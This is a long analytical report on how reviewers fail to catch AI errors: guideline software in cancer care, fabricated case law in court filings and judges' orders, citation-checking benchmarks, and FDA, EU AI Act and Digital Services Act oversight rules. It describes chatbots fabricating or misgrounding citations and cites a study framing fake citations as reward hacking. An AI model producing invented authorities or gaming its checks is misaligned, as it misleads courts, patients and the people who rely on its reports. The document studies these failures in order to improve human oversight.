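The strongest practical case for guideline-based software is that doctors often fail to follow guidelines. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of software for the meetings at which specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment. One of the earliest systems, OncoDoc2, used a decision tree based on breast cancer guidelines. In a French study of 316 patients, the share of decisions that followed the guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4% after OncoDoc2 was introduced.

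An increase that large could matter a great deal to patients. Some departures from a guideline are oversights, and a reminder can correct them, as the correct alerts did for Lyell's students. But this was a before-and-after study, so other changes may have contributed. Wu and colleagues credit the software in their text, but in their summary table they describe the comparison as before and after "MDT implementation", where MDT refers to the specialist meetings. The meetings might have raised adherence by themselves.

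Even if the software caused the entire increase in adherence, that would not show that clinicians caught more errors. Adherence is the share of decisions that match the guideline, whether or not the guideline suits the patient. The figures below are invented. Suppose the guideline suits 90 patients out of 100, and the other ten would do better with a different treatment.

| | Before the software | With the software |
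|---|---|---|
| Guideline followed, 90 patients it suits | 75 | 85 |
| Guideline followed, 10 patients it does not suit | 4 | 8 |
| Adherence | 79% | 93% |
| Right decisions | 81 | 87 |

Adherence rises by 14 points and doctors make six more correct decisions, so the software is worth having. But if it recommends the guideline treatment for everyone, it is wrong for the ten patients whom the guideline doesn't suit. Doctors would depart from the guideline for six of these patients without the software, but for only two with it. The software therefore leads to four more mistakes, which raise the adherence figure as if they were improvements.

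Studies of another system, Oncoguide, show how often such patients come up. Among 109 patients with colorectal cancer, the software and the specialists agreed on 81%. In 92% of the disagreements, the guideline had no recommendation for the patient's situation. In a later study of breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, specialists departed from the software's advice because of a patient's age or other illnesses, features of the tumour, enrolment in a clinical trial, or an outdated guideline. For patients like these, the software could quote a guideline accurately and still misapply it.

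Language models can also give advice that follows guidelines but that doctors don't agree with. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a model's recommendations on breathing support for 20 patients. The recommendations were consistent with published guidelines in 95% of cases, but the physicians agreed with only 65%, so they did not agree with at least six recommendations that followed the guidelines. They found that the model had left out clinically important information in six cases and that its explanation contained a clinically significant mistake in three. These physicians had been asked to look for faults, so a doctor using the model on a busy ward would probably notice fewer.

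## False authorities in court filings and orders

In April 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, nearly put invented case law into an order. He was serving as special master, an outside official whom a court appoints to handle part of a case, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute. The two sides disagreed about whether the insurer could withhold internal documents, and the plaintiff's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief on the question. Wilner wrote in his order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) that the brief's authorities had "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him, so he looked them up to learn more.

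One of the two cited cases was real, but it did not contain the long quotation in the brief. The other, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not seem to exist. Wilner searched by citation and by party name and found nothing.

Wilner emailed the lawyers at about four that afternoon, and by six they had sent a new version without the two errors. It included a genuine quotation from the real decision but gave the wrong page number, and it cited an Arizona decision for a sentence about how California courts treat insurers. It also still contained about half a dozen of the AI's other errors, which Wilner learned of only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves. He eventually counted about nine faulty citations out of 27, only two of which he had found on his first look.

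The false authorities made the argument more attractive, but they also gave Wilner something to look up. In the chatbot experiments, people who checked sources tended to have doubts already. Wilner checked because he was interested, and a judge has good reason to read a decision before quoting it. That reason applies only to the authorities the judge wants to use, which may be why Wilner missed most of the bad citations at first.

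Wilner's knowledge of the law might not have helped him without a search. He remarked that the invented material was not far off in describing the law. An expert who only compared it with what he already knew could easily have found nothing wrong, so the detection rate without checking, d0, may have been very low.

Lawyers at two firms should have caught the errors before Wilner saw them. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know the research came from an AI and did not ask. Automation bias may explain the first lawyer's mistake but not theirs, because they thought they were relying on a colleague. Wilner struck the plaintiff's briefs on the issue and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

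The first well-known case of this kind was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, as Verma (2026) recounts in *Is this Citation on Point?*

### Errors that got past several reviewers

False authorities have also appeared in judges' own orders. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after parties pointed out errors. Both explained themselves that October in letters answering questions from Senator Charles Grassley.

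Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research a securities ruling, against the rules of Neals's chambers. The ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled, withdrawn opinions* reports that the ruling misstated case outcomes and contained fake quotations. The ruling stood for 22 days before defence counsel wrote to the judge. In the other case, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. The order referred to allegations, parties and declarations that did not exist. The defendants asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it.

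Both judges said that drafts normally go through several rounds of review, including citation-checking software, but that an early draft had gone onto the public docket without that review. Neither judge said in his letter whether he had read the draft himself.

R Street's *Due Processing* presents the two orders as examples of automation bias. The intern and the clerk may well have trusted the AI too much. But if the judges' accounts are right, the drafts got no later review, so no later reviewer deferred to the AI.

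Judges may also not know when to check for AI errors. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 45% of the federal judges surveyed said others in their chambers did not use AI, but several were unsure what their staff did.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and has staff print and attach each cited case. The printouts should expose an invented case or quotation, but not a citation to a declaration that isn't in the record, because a clerk can catch that only by checking the case file.

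In the spring of 2026, the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) told a New York bankruptcy court that an emergency motion it had filed nine days earlier contained AI hallucinations. The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI, and they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". Someone had not followed the firm's AI policy, and its separate review of citations missed the errors, which lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found.

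The firm corrected 21 paragraphs of the motion. It changed volume and page numbers, turned a supposed quotation into a paraphrase, and deleted a passage that quoted section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis". It also found mistakes it did not blame on AI in related documents, including one that confused a section of the Code with a procedural rule. The firm's letter does not say whether the reviewers had opened the cited sources, so they may have not checked them, or checked and missed the errors.

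Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch false citations either. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a court found several non-existent cases in a defendant's motion to send a dispute to arbitration. The plaintiff's lawyers had good reason to attack the motion but had not mentioned the false cases, and the court asked them why.

| Case | Who should have checked | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | Lawyers at two firms | The special master |
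| Neals's ruling | The judge's chambers | Defence counsel |
| Wingate's order | The judge's chambers | The defendants |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | The firm's lawyers and its citation review | The opposing firm |
| *Nuvola* | The defendant's lawyers | The court |

Several layers of review can still let false citations through, because each person may assume that someone else has checked. If three people each caught 60% of false citations and their misses were unrelated, only about 6% would get through. The share is higher when their misses are related, as they often are. In *Lacey*, lawyers at two firms handled the research, and none of them appears to have verified it.

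In all five cases, someone outside the office that wrote the document found the errors. These cases don't show how often offices catch their own mistakes, because a false citation that a colleague deletes before filing never becomes an incident.

### What a count of incidents leaves out

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) combined their own research at Princeton University with public collections and identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. The number has grown every year.

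It is tempting to read that as a measure of how badly lawyers check, but the count depends on two unknowns:

known incidents = filings with false citations × share that someone finds and reports

The number of known incidents doesn't give a detection rate, because the total number of bad filings is unknown. If readers find half of the bad filings, 1,000 known incidents mean a total of 2,000, but if they find one in ten, the total is 10,000 and 9,000 have gone unnoticed. The count could also rise because judges and opponents have started looking harder, which would be an improvement.

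According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the federal courts' administrative office keeps no statistics on judges who withdraw opinions because of hallucinations. One court, quoted in the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, urged all parties to report citation errors because "the risk is too great that such errors will persist undetected".

Collections of incidents also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that *Booth v. Allstate* is missing from it. Whether a real case supports a proposition is more often arguable, and a judge who disagrees with a lawyer's reading may reject the argument without recording a false citation.

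Liu and colleagues also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to write legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of citations that were fabricated fell from around 25% in GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Newer models gave more citations per document and cited lesser-known cases, so a checker has more to look up and is less likely to recognise a case from memory.

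### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could take over some of the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when lawyers were unlikely to be using language models, and planted false citations in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, most of them wrong. They then gave several models search tools and asked them to check 390 of the 1,300 passages for errors.

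GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4%, meaning that it found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score was 55.0%. F1 combines recall, R, with precision, P, the share of the model's flags that pointed to real errors:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Rearranging gives the precision:

P = F1 × R/(2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844/(1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

About 59 of every 100 flags from GPT-5, released in August 2025, were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, raised far fewer false alarms when run in Anthropic's Claude Code agent, reaching 76.1% precision and an F1 of 68.8%. It found only 62.8% of the errors, so a person using it would have fewer false alarms to sort through but would have to find more of the errors alone.

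False alarms would be a bigger burden in practice, because about a quarter of the citations in the full set of excerpts contained an error, and most briefs presumably have far fewer. Based on the published figures, GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alarms for every 100 sound citations, and Claude about six. These rates are approximate because a flag could refer to a quotation or a claim instead of a whole citation. The table applies the rates to a hypothetical brief with 100 citations, two of them false, and assumes each flag takes a person five minutes to investigate.

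| | Errors flagged, on average | False alarms | Time to investigate the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7 | 39 | About 3 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 6 | About 35 minutes |

Checking all 100 citations by hand at the same speed would take more than eight hours, so even GPT-5 would save time. But its user would have to clear about 23 false alarms for every real error, and someone who has just cleared 20 in a row may not look at the next flag carefully enough to catch a real error.

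Some false alarms come from poor access to legal sources. The test included 132 sound citations that the models could not look up in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them, Claude about 11%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%. A lawyer with a subscription to Westlaw, a commercial database, could quickly confirm most of these citations. People who represent themselves usually have no subscription and might delete a sound citation.

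GPT-5 also found errors that the researchers had not planted. More than a dozen were typing mistakes in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, or volume 216 for a case in volume 276. These mistakes are mostly harmless, but they suggest that people do not catch every error even in professional appeal briefs.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of error, each taking more work to catch than the last. The table shows the share of each kind that the two models found.

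| Planted error | What a checker has to do | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | Look up the citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and citation belong to different cases | Look up both | 100% | 83.8% |
| A word or two of a quotation is wrong | Search the text of the decision | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The decision does not support the claim | Read and understand the decision | 83.2% | 66.4% |
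| The page number is wrong | Read the cited page | 52.8% | – |

The paper reports 3.6% for Claude on page numbers, plus or minus 14 points, which looks like a misprint. In any case, no model reliably detected wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of decisions often lack page numbers.

The first two kinds are fabricated citations, and the other three are misgrounded. The near-perfect results for non-existent cases may be inflated, because the researchers invented those cases using series of law reports that do not exist. The false citation to *Booth v. Allstate* named a real series and looked ordinary.

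Even checking that a case exists can go wrong if the checker stops too early. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an automated judge that ruled on nearly half of its legal citations after a single lookup and classified 90% of those as real. One search often confirms that a case with that name exists, but not that the volume and page belong to it. Wilner avoided this error by searching for both the name and the volume and page.

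Asking another chatbot whether a case exists is a poor substitute for looking it up in a legal database. McLaren and Rowe gave several AI models a citation to a case that did not exist. Some flagged it as fictitious, but others described the case convincingly and occasionally cited real cases or legislation.

Legal research tools that search real documents before answering have made fabrication less common, but they can still misdescribe real decisions. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford studied such tools and extended an earlier classification of legal hallucinations to cover them. The problem persists. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

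Verma tested how well models can judge whether a cited source supports a passage when they don't have to search for the source. He took real citations from court opinions and briefs, then either swapped in a different case or changed only the page number. Each model received the passage and the text of the cited page or document. The 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the errors when the replacement case came from an unrelated document. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

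Verma found that models often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the right topic. Newer or more capable models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 36.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions, fewer than the two less capable Claude Sonnet models in the test, but it wrongly flagged just 4.1% of sound citations. GPT-4o caught 60.6% and wrongly flagged 34.9%. When told to verify support on the cited page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

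A wrong page number is usually a minor fault, and Wilner put it at the mild end of the errors in *Lacey*. The result still matters because reviewers who accept a source because it is on the right topic would also miss more serious misgrounded citations. A hurried referee could make this mistake with NRS 612.383, which does concern misconduct at work.

AI does better when it is given the whole decision and asked to judge a specific claim about it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, wrote 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court, some accurate and others subtly altered, such as by changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". The best models labelled up to 97% correctly. The models were worse at recognising claims that the decision did not address than claims it contradicted. A contradiction can be traced to a specific sentence, but no sentence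 marks an omission, such as the missing evidence in the Los Angeles debt cases.

None of these three tests covers misapplied rules. The housekeeper's draft would pass every check in the table, because NRS 612.385 exists and the quotation is accurate. All three also focus on court decisions, and Verma deliberately left out statutes and regulations, the rules cited most by benefits offices.

A precedent can also be real and correctly quoted but overruled by a later court. Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener does not record whether a decision still stands, so a checker who relied on it could confirm the quotation and miss that the case had been overruled. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) argues that more filings now cite real cases in confident prose but show no sign that a lawyer has thought about how the law applies. This is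 a commentator's impression rather than a count, but one would expect such an increase if lawyers learned to screen out fabricated cases and did little else.

### Lawyers and judges remain untested

No known experiment has measured how many planted false citations lawyers or judges catch when reading briefs. The benchmarks test software, and the incidents can't be used to calculate a catch rate because the total number of false citations is unknown.

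The closest evidence comes from a small exercise in Verma's study. Three legal analysts judged whether 23 citations from court opinions and 23 from briefs were on point, and agreed with his labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Verma used the exercise to validate his labels rather than to test the analysts. Most of the labels were the same, so someone who gave that answer nearly every time could have scored well without detecting much. The analysts also knew they were there to judge citations, whereas a judge reading a brief is mainly trying to decide a case.

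Survey evidence is limited to self-reports. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who said they had come across fabricated citations also said they checked more often. Finding fabrications may have made them more careful, or they may have found more because they already checked more often.

A law school could fill part of the gap in an afternoon, using the excerpts that Liu and colleagues have built. Students or practising lawyers would get a normal drafting or ruling task, with no hint that the study was about citations, and a legal database that logged what they opened. The study would measure the checking rate, c, and the detection rate for each kind of error. It would also show whether lawyers check the authorities that impress them, as Wilner did, or the ones that look odd.

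### Promises to check and proof of checking

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Wilner applied in *Lacey*, anyone who presents a brief already certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal contentions have a basis in the law. This requirement did not lead anyone at the two firms to look up the cases.

Newer proposals are more specific. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would require anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. California also requires its courts to adopt generative AI policies that address hallucinations.

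In the cost-benefit account of checking, these rules raise the loss that a lawyer expects from an error but do not make checking quicker. They may also raise the perceived chance of error by reminding lawyers that AI invents cases, and some evidence suggests that specific reminders help. In a Boston University study described by Scientific American, students who had heard that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately were more likely to verify its summaries, though a similar warning about mathematics had no significant effect. But Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had been warned that AI invents cases, in training that the firm tracked, and this did not prevent errors.

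Penalties and the number of incidents have both grown. Liu and colleagues quote judges who say that lighter sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. That inference is reasonable, but many more people now use AI to write briefs, and the number of incidents might have grown faster without penalties. Penalties also do little to deter people who represent themselves and don't know that AI invents cases.

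A specific certification works best against fabricated citations, because a lawyer can meet it by looking up each case. It protects less against misgrounded citations, because lawyers can honestly disagree about what a decision means, and so about whether a citation is "accurate." A lawyer could truthfully certify the housekeeper's draft under either proposal, because nothing in it is invented.

Proof of checking would help the next reader more than a promise would. Wingate's printouts, for example, put the text of each case in front of whoever reviews the draft. A court could ask lawyers to attach the page they rely on for each important authority, with the passage marked. The lawyer would then have to find the page, and the judge and the other side could compare it with the claim in seconds. These pages would resemble the source passages that helped people catch errors in the CSIRO experiment,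 though a lawyer would choose a favourable page and could leave out the exception on the next one. The requirement would also need a limit, since the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

Free access to case law would make checking cheaper for everyone. In Canada, the non-profit website CanLII provides court judgments from every jurisdiction for free, and one tribunal there observed that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues doubt that US courts can expect the same of people without a lawyer, because free databases are incomplete and commercial ones can charge up to $100 per query.

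Courts may also come to accept a clean report from citation-checking software as evidence of a reasonable inquiry. That would be risky if lawyers stopped checking citations the software didn't flag. Suppose a lawyer working alone would catch 70% of false citations. If she instead investigates only Claude's flags, and gets every one right, she catches 63%. If she also does her own full check, and her misses are unrelated to the software's, she catches 89%. The real gain would be smaller, because people and software probably both struggle with the subtler errors. The medical students in Lyell's experiment seem to have let alerts replace much of their own checking, since they seldom opened the relevant reference entry when an alert was missing.

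## Laws that rely on reviewers seeing the basis of an output

Rule 11 makes lawyers vouch for their own citations, but some laws on software and platforms require a company to show the basis for an output so that someone else can check it. A US statute exempts some medical software from regulation if doctors can review the reasons for its advice. The EU's AI Act is meant to keep human overseers alert to automation bias, and its Digital Services Act makes platforms tell users which rule they broke. None of these laws requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

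### Software that a doctor can review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. Congress created an exception in 2016. To qualify, software must use ordinary medical information, not images or signals such as heart tracings, and must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for" its recommendations, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them.

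The exception spares developers from seeking FDA clearance. It depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a program could qualify even if hardly any doctor opened the guideline behind its advice.

The agency explains how it reads the exception in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. It recommends that the software or its labelling disclose:

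- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what patient information it needs and how to obtain it
- how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatments for kidney failure. It identifies the practice guideline, describes how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. This could help doctors catch misapplied rules, because they can compare each condition in the guideline with the patient. But a match described in persuasive prose is a rationale, and in most of the experiments on rationales, people accepted more wrong answers.

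The FDA does not consider a bare reference enough. In another of its examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the test because doctors cannot read the full study reports or see which studies most closely match the patient. Without the source, a doctor has little chance of catching a misgrounded citation. But access to the source does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch an error, since nearly half of Lyell's students who opened the drug reference still followed a false alarm.

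### How the FDA's treatment of automation bias has changed

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA raised automation bias when discussing whether software supports or replaces a professional's judgement. It expected exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. In January 2026, it moved automation bias to the discussion of whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

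The FDA also relaxed its position on software that gives only one recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is an enforcement policy, not an exemption as Cooley describes it, and the FDA could reverse it without any change in the statute.

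The new policy allows software to give a single recommendation, although people in the German experiment corrected fewer of the AI's errors after a single suggestion than after arguments about several laws. When only one treatment is suitable, listing unsuitable ones would not help a doctor. But the software may have wrongly ruled out the alternatives, and a doctor who sees only one option is not reminded of the others.

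Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved this restriction from one condition to another but kept its overall approach, and it has yet to settle which decisions count as urgent. The 6 January version still mentioned urgency under the old condition, which an article in the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. The FDA deleted the mention on 29 January.

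The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information. That is plausible, but people also defer to software when they are not in a hurry, as the students in Lyell's study did with no time limit.

Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with only one article, from 2004, before smartphones were widely used. That is a fair criticism of the footnote, but later experiments with doctors support the concern better than that article does, and could also have helped the FDA decide which disclosures to recommend.

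In its guidance, the FDA does not ask developers to measure how well doctors detect errors. It says developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases", but such a test could include only correct recommendations and still show that doctors can find and understand a guideline. The clinical studies it wants developers to describe concern the algorithm's performance, not the doctor's.

To show that the exception works as Congress assumed, a developer would have to plant wrong recommendations and compare how many of them doctors reject with and without the disclosures. The FDA does not review exempt software, so it would not normally see such results even if a developer had them.

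### Awareness of automation bias in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must be supplied to users in a form that enables human overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to follow the system automatically or trust it too much. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to override it.

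Article 14 does not require an AI system to cite a rule. A citation could help a supplier meet the duty to make outputs interpretable, but it could also make the duty on automation bias harder to meet if it makes a wrong output look more authoritative.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and public services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

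A system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a benefits office could use an existing tool until then without meeting Article 14.

The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they weakened a related duty. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They must now support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

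### Who can prevent the bias

The AI Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's division of responsibility between the two does not match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 makes providers, who control the system's design and instructions, responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. But the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where workload, training, tiredness and accountability also affect it.

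If a European benefits office bought a tool like Nevada's, the provider could put a warning beside every draft but could not stop the office from giving reviewers only three minutes per case. Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and hold deployers responsible for the causes of automation bias that they control. The Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles and could use them to settle the point.

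They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to tell people that automation bias exists. The experiments suggest that telling them would achieve little. Lyell's students knew that the alerts could be wrong, and DeepMind's raters saw a warning on every screen, yet both groups followed many of the AI's mistakes.

A provider could go further and cast doubt on every output. That might raise the error detection rate, D, but overseers would also reject more correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this could also harm the people whose cases are being decided. For example, if an AI correctly recommended paying the housekeeper, an overly suspicious referee might refuse her. The Act names automation bias but not the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms. This omission may reflect a preference for human mistakes over mistakes that people adopt from a machine.

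The Act also exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they are not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give a system more influence than its provider intended, and that the exemption removes the duty meant to address that bias.

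### Proving that a warning worked

The duty is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. One bad decision does not prove automation bias, because an unbiased overseer could have made the same mistake. Researchers normally establish the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that recreating an office's review process for a court case would usually cost too much.

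They think courts will rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could examine the warnings that overseers received, or look for decisions made too quickly to allow careful review. A referee who signed a draft after 20 seconds almost certainly had not read the cited statute, but signing after five minutes would not prove that the referee had read it, let alone applied it properly.

Courts also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example, taken from earlier research, in which a provider treats a system as unfair if it selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law does not depend on the 80% threshold. The only way to judge whether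 a legal proceeding reached the correct outcome is through another legal proceeding.

Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because researchers can establish that a statute does not exist or that a quotation is false without a court ruling. For misapplied rules, they could use cases that several experts had decided independently and leave out any on which the experts disagreed. That would make the answer key more reliable, but the test would omit some of the hardest cases.

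*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with checklists. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that overseers have had training and know about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed and corrected wrong outputs. The test would measure D directly, whereas an office could pass the checklist with a D of zero.

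Testing is expensive, however, and the results may not carry over to another office. An organisation might have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists first and adding tests where the checklist results are unclear. But a complete set of training certificates can give a clear checklist result even if reviewers miss errors, so it would be safer to choose which systems to test based on the harm their errors could do.

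Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to require it for every high-risk system. They propose that technical standards at least refer to current research on how people work with AI.

European standards bodies have since drafted a standard on human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards organisation DIN, lists the draft's contents, which include separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Both clauses fit on one page, so the testing clause cannot set out a detailed method. According to DIN, the consultation on the draft ran until 7 October 2026. If the final version required planting errors and counting how many reviewers caught, the duty of awareness would become one that an auditor could measure.

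EU data protection rules restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, and how much a person relied on a machine already matters under them. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a loan decision formally made by a person depended decisively on an automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under the data protection rules. The court's question concerns reliance in general, though, which might include a lender's heavy reliance on a score that is nearly always right.

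### Reasons for the person affected

The EU's Digital Services Act, whose reporting rules were the background to the German experiment, also governs what platforms tell people whose content they restrict. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post as illegal must usually give the post's author "a reference to the legal ground relied on" and explain why it considers the post illegal. If it removes the post for breaking its own terms, it must identify and explain the contractual ground. It must also tell the author about any use of automation in the decision and how to challenge the decision.

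These statements exist mainly to let people contest decisions. The author can complain to the platform or take the dispute to an independent body or a court. The platform cannot decide the complaint by automated means alone. Without knowing the ground for the decision, the author would have to guess what to argue against.

A citation can serve this purpose even when it doesn't help the reviewer inside the organisation. In the housekeeper's case, the reference to NRS 612.385 might reassure a referee who checks that the quotation is accurate. The housekeeper can use the same reference in her denial letter to identify the rule she needs to contest. She knows why she missed her shifts, and a lawyer could find the case law that the draft leaves out. She also has more reason to check than the referee does, because she has far more to lose.

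But an appeal can correct a mistake only if someone brings one. Let D be the share of the AI's wrongful restrictions that moderators catch, a the share of the remaining authors who appeal, and s the share of those appeals that succeed. The share of wrongful restrictions that anyone corrects is then

D + (1 − D)·a·s

The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that 60% of these appeals succeed and that stating the ground triples the share of authors who appeal, but also that moderators who see the AI's choice of ground before deciding catch fewer errors.

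| Invented case | Caught by moderators | Remaining authors who appeal | Corrected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the AI's ground, and authors get no reasons | 50% | 5% | 51.5% |
| Moderators see the AI's ground, and authors get reasons | 45% | 15% | 50.0% |
| Moderators choose the ground themselves, and authors get reasons | 50% | 15% | 54.5% |

In the second case, three times as many authors appeal, but the extra appeals do not make up for a five-point fall in detection by moderators. The third case avoids this trade-off because a platform can give the author a full statement of reasons without showing the moderator the AI's proposed ground first. The moderator could read the post and the policy, choose a ground, and only then compare it with the AI's.

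Article 17 also helps only when an AI wrongly restricts content. If it wrongly leaves a threatening post online, there is no restriction to explain and the author has no reason to appeal. A person who reported the post can challenge the decision but does not receive the detailed statement that Article 17 requires.

Researchers could test whether statements of reasons help people contest decisions by randomly varying how specific the statements are. If specific reasons help, they should lead more people to appeal wrongful restrictions, and more of those appeals to succeed, without a similar rise in appeals against correct restrictions. To test whether the cited ground helps moderators, researchers would need a separate experiment that planted wrong restrictions and wrong grounds among the AI's proposals.

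The Digital Services Act requires more statistics than the other two laws, but not how many of the software's mistakes moderators catch. Platforms must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. They must also report how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision, but a low reversal rate could mean either that moderators make few mistakes or that the staff who handle complaints defer to the original decision.

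Online platforms above a certain size must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission. Researchers can count how often platforms cite each ground, but they cannot tell from the database alone whether the ground was right, because the entries do not reproduce the posts. The largest platforms must undergo independent audits too. The European Union's 2026 amendments make the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessing AI built into those platforms. Auditors with access to the posts could test moderators with planted errors, though neither law requires this.
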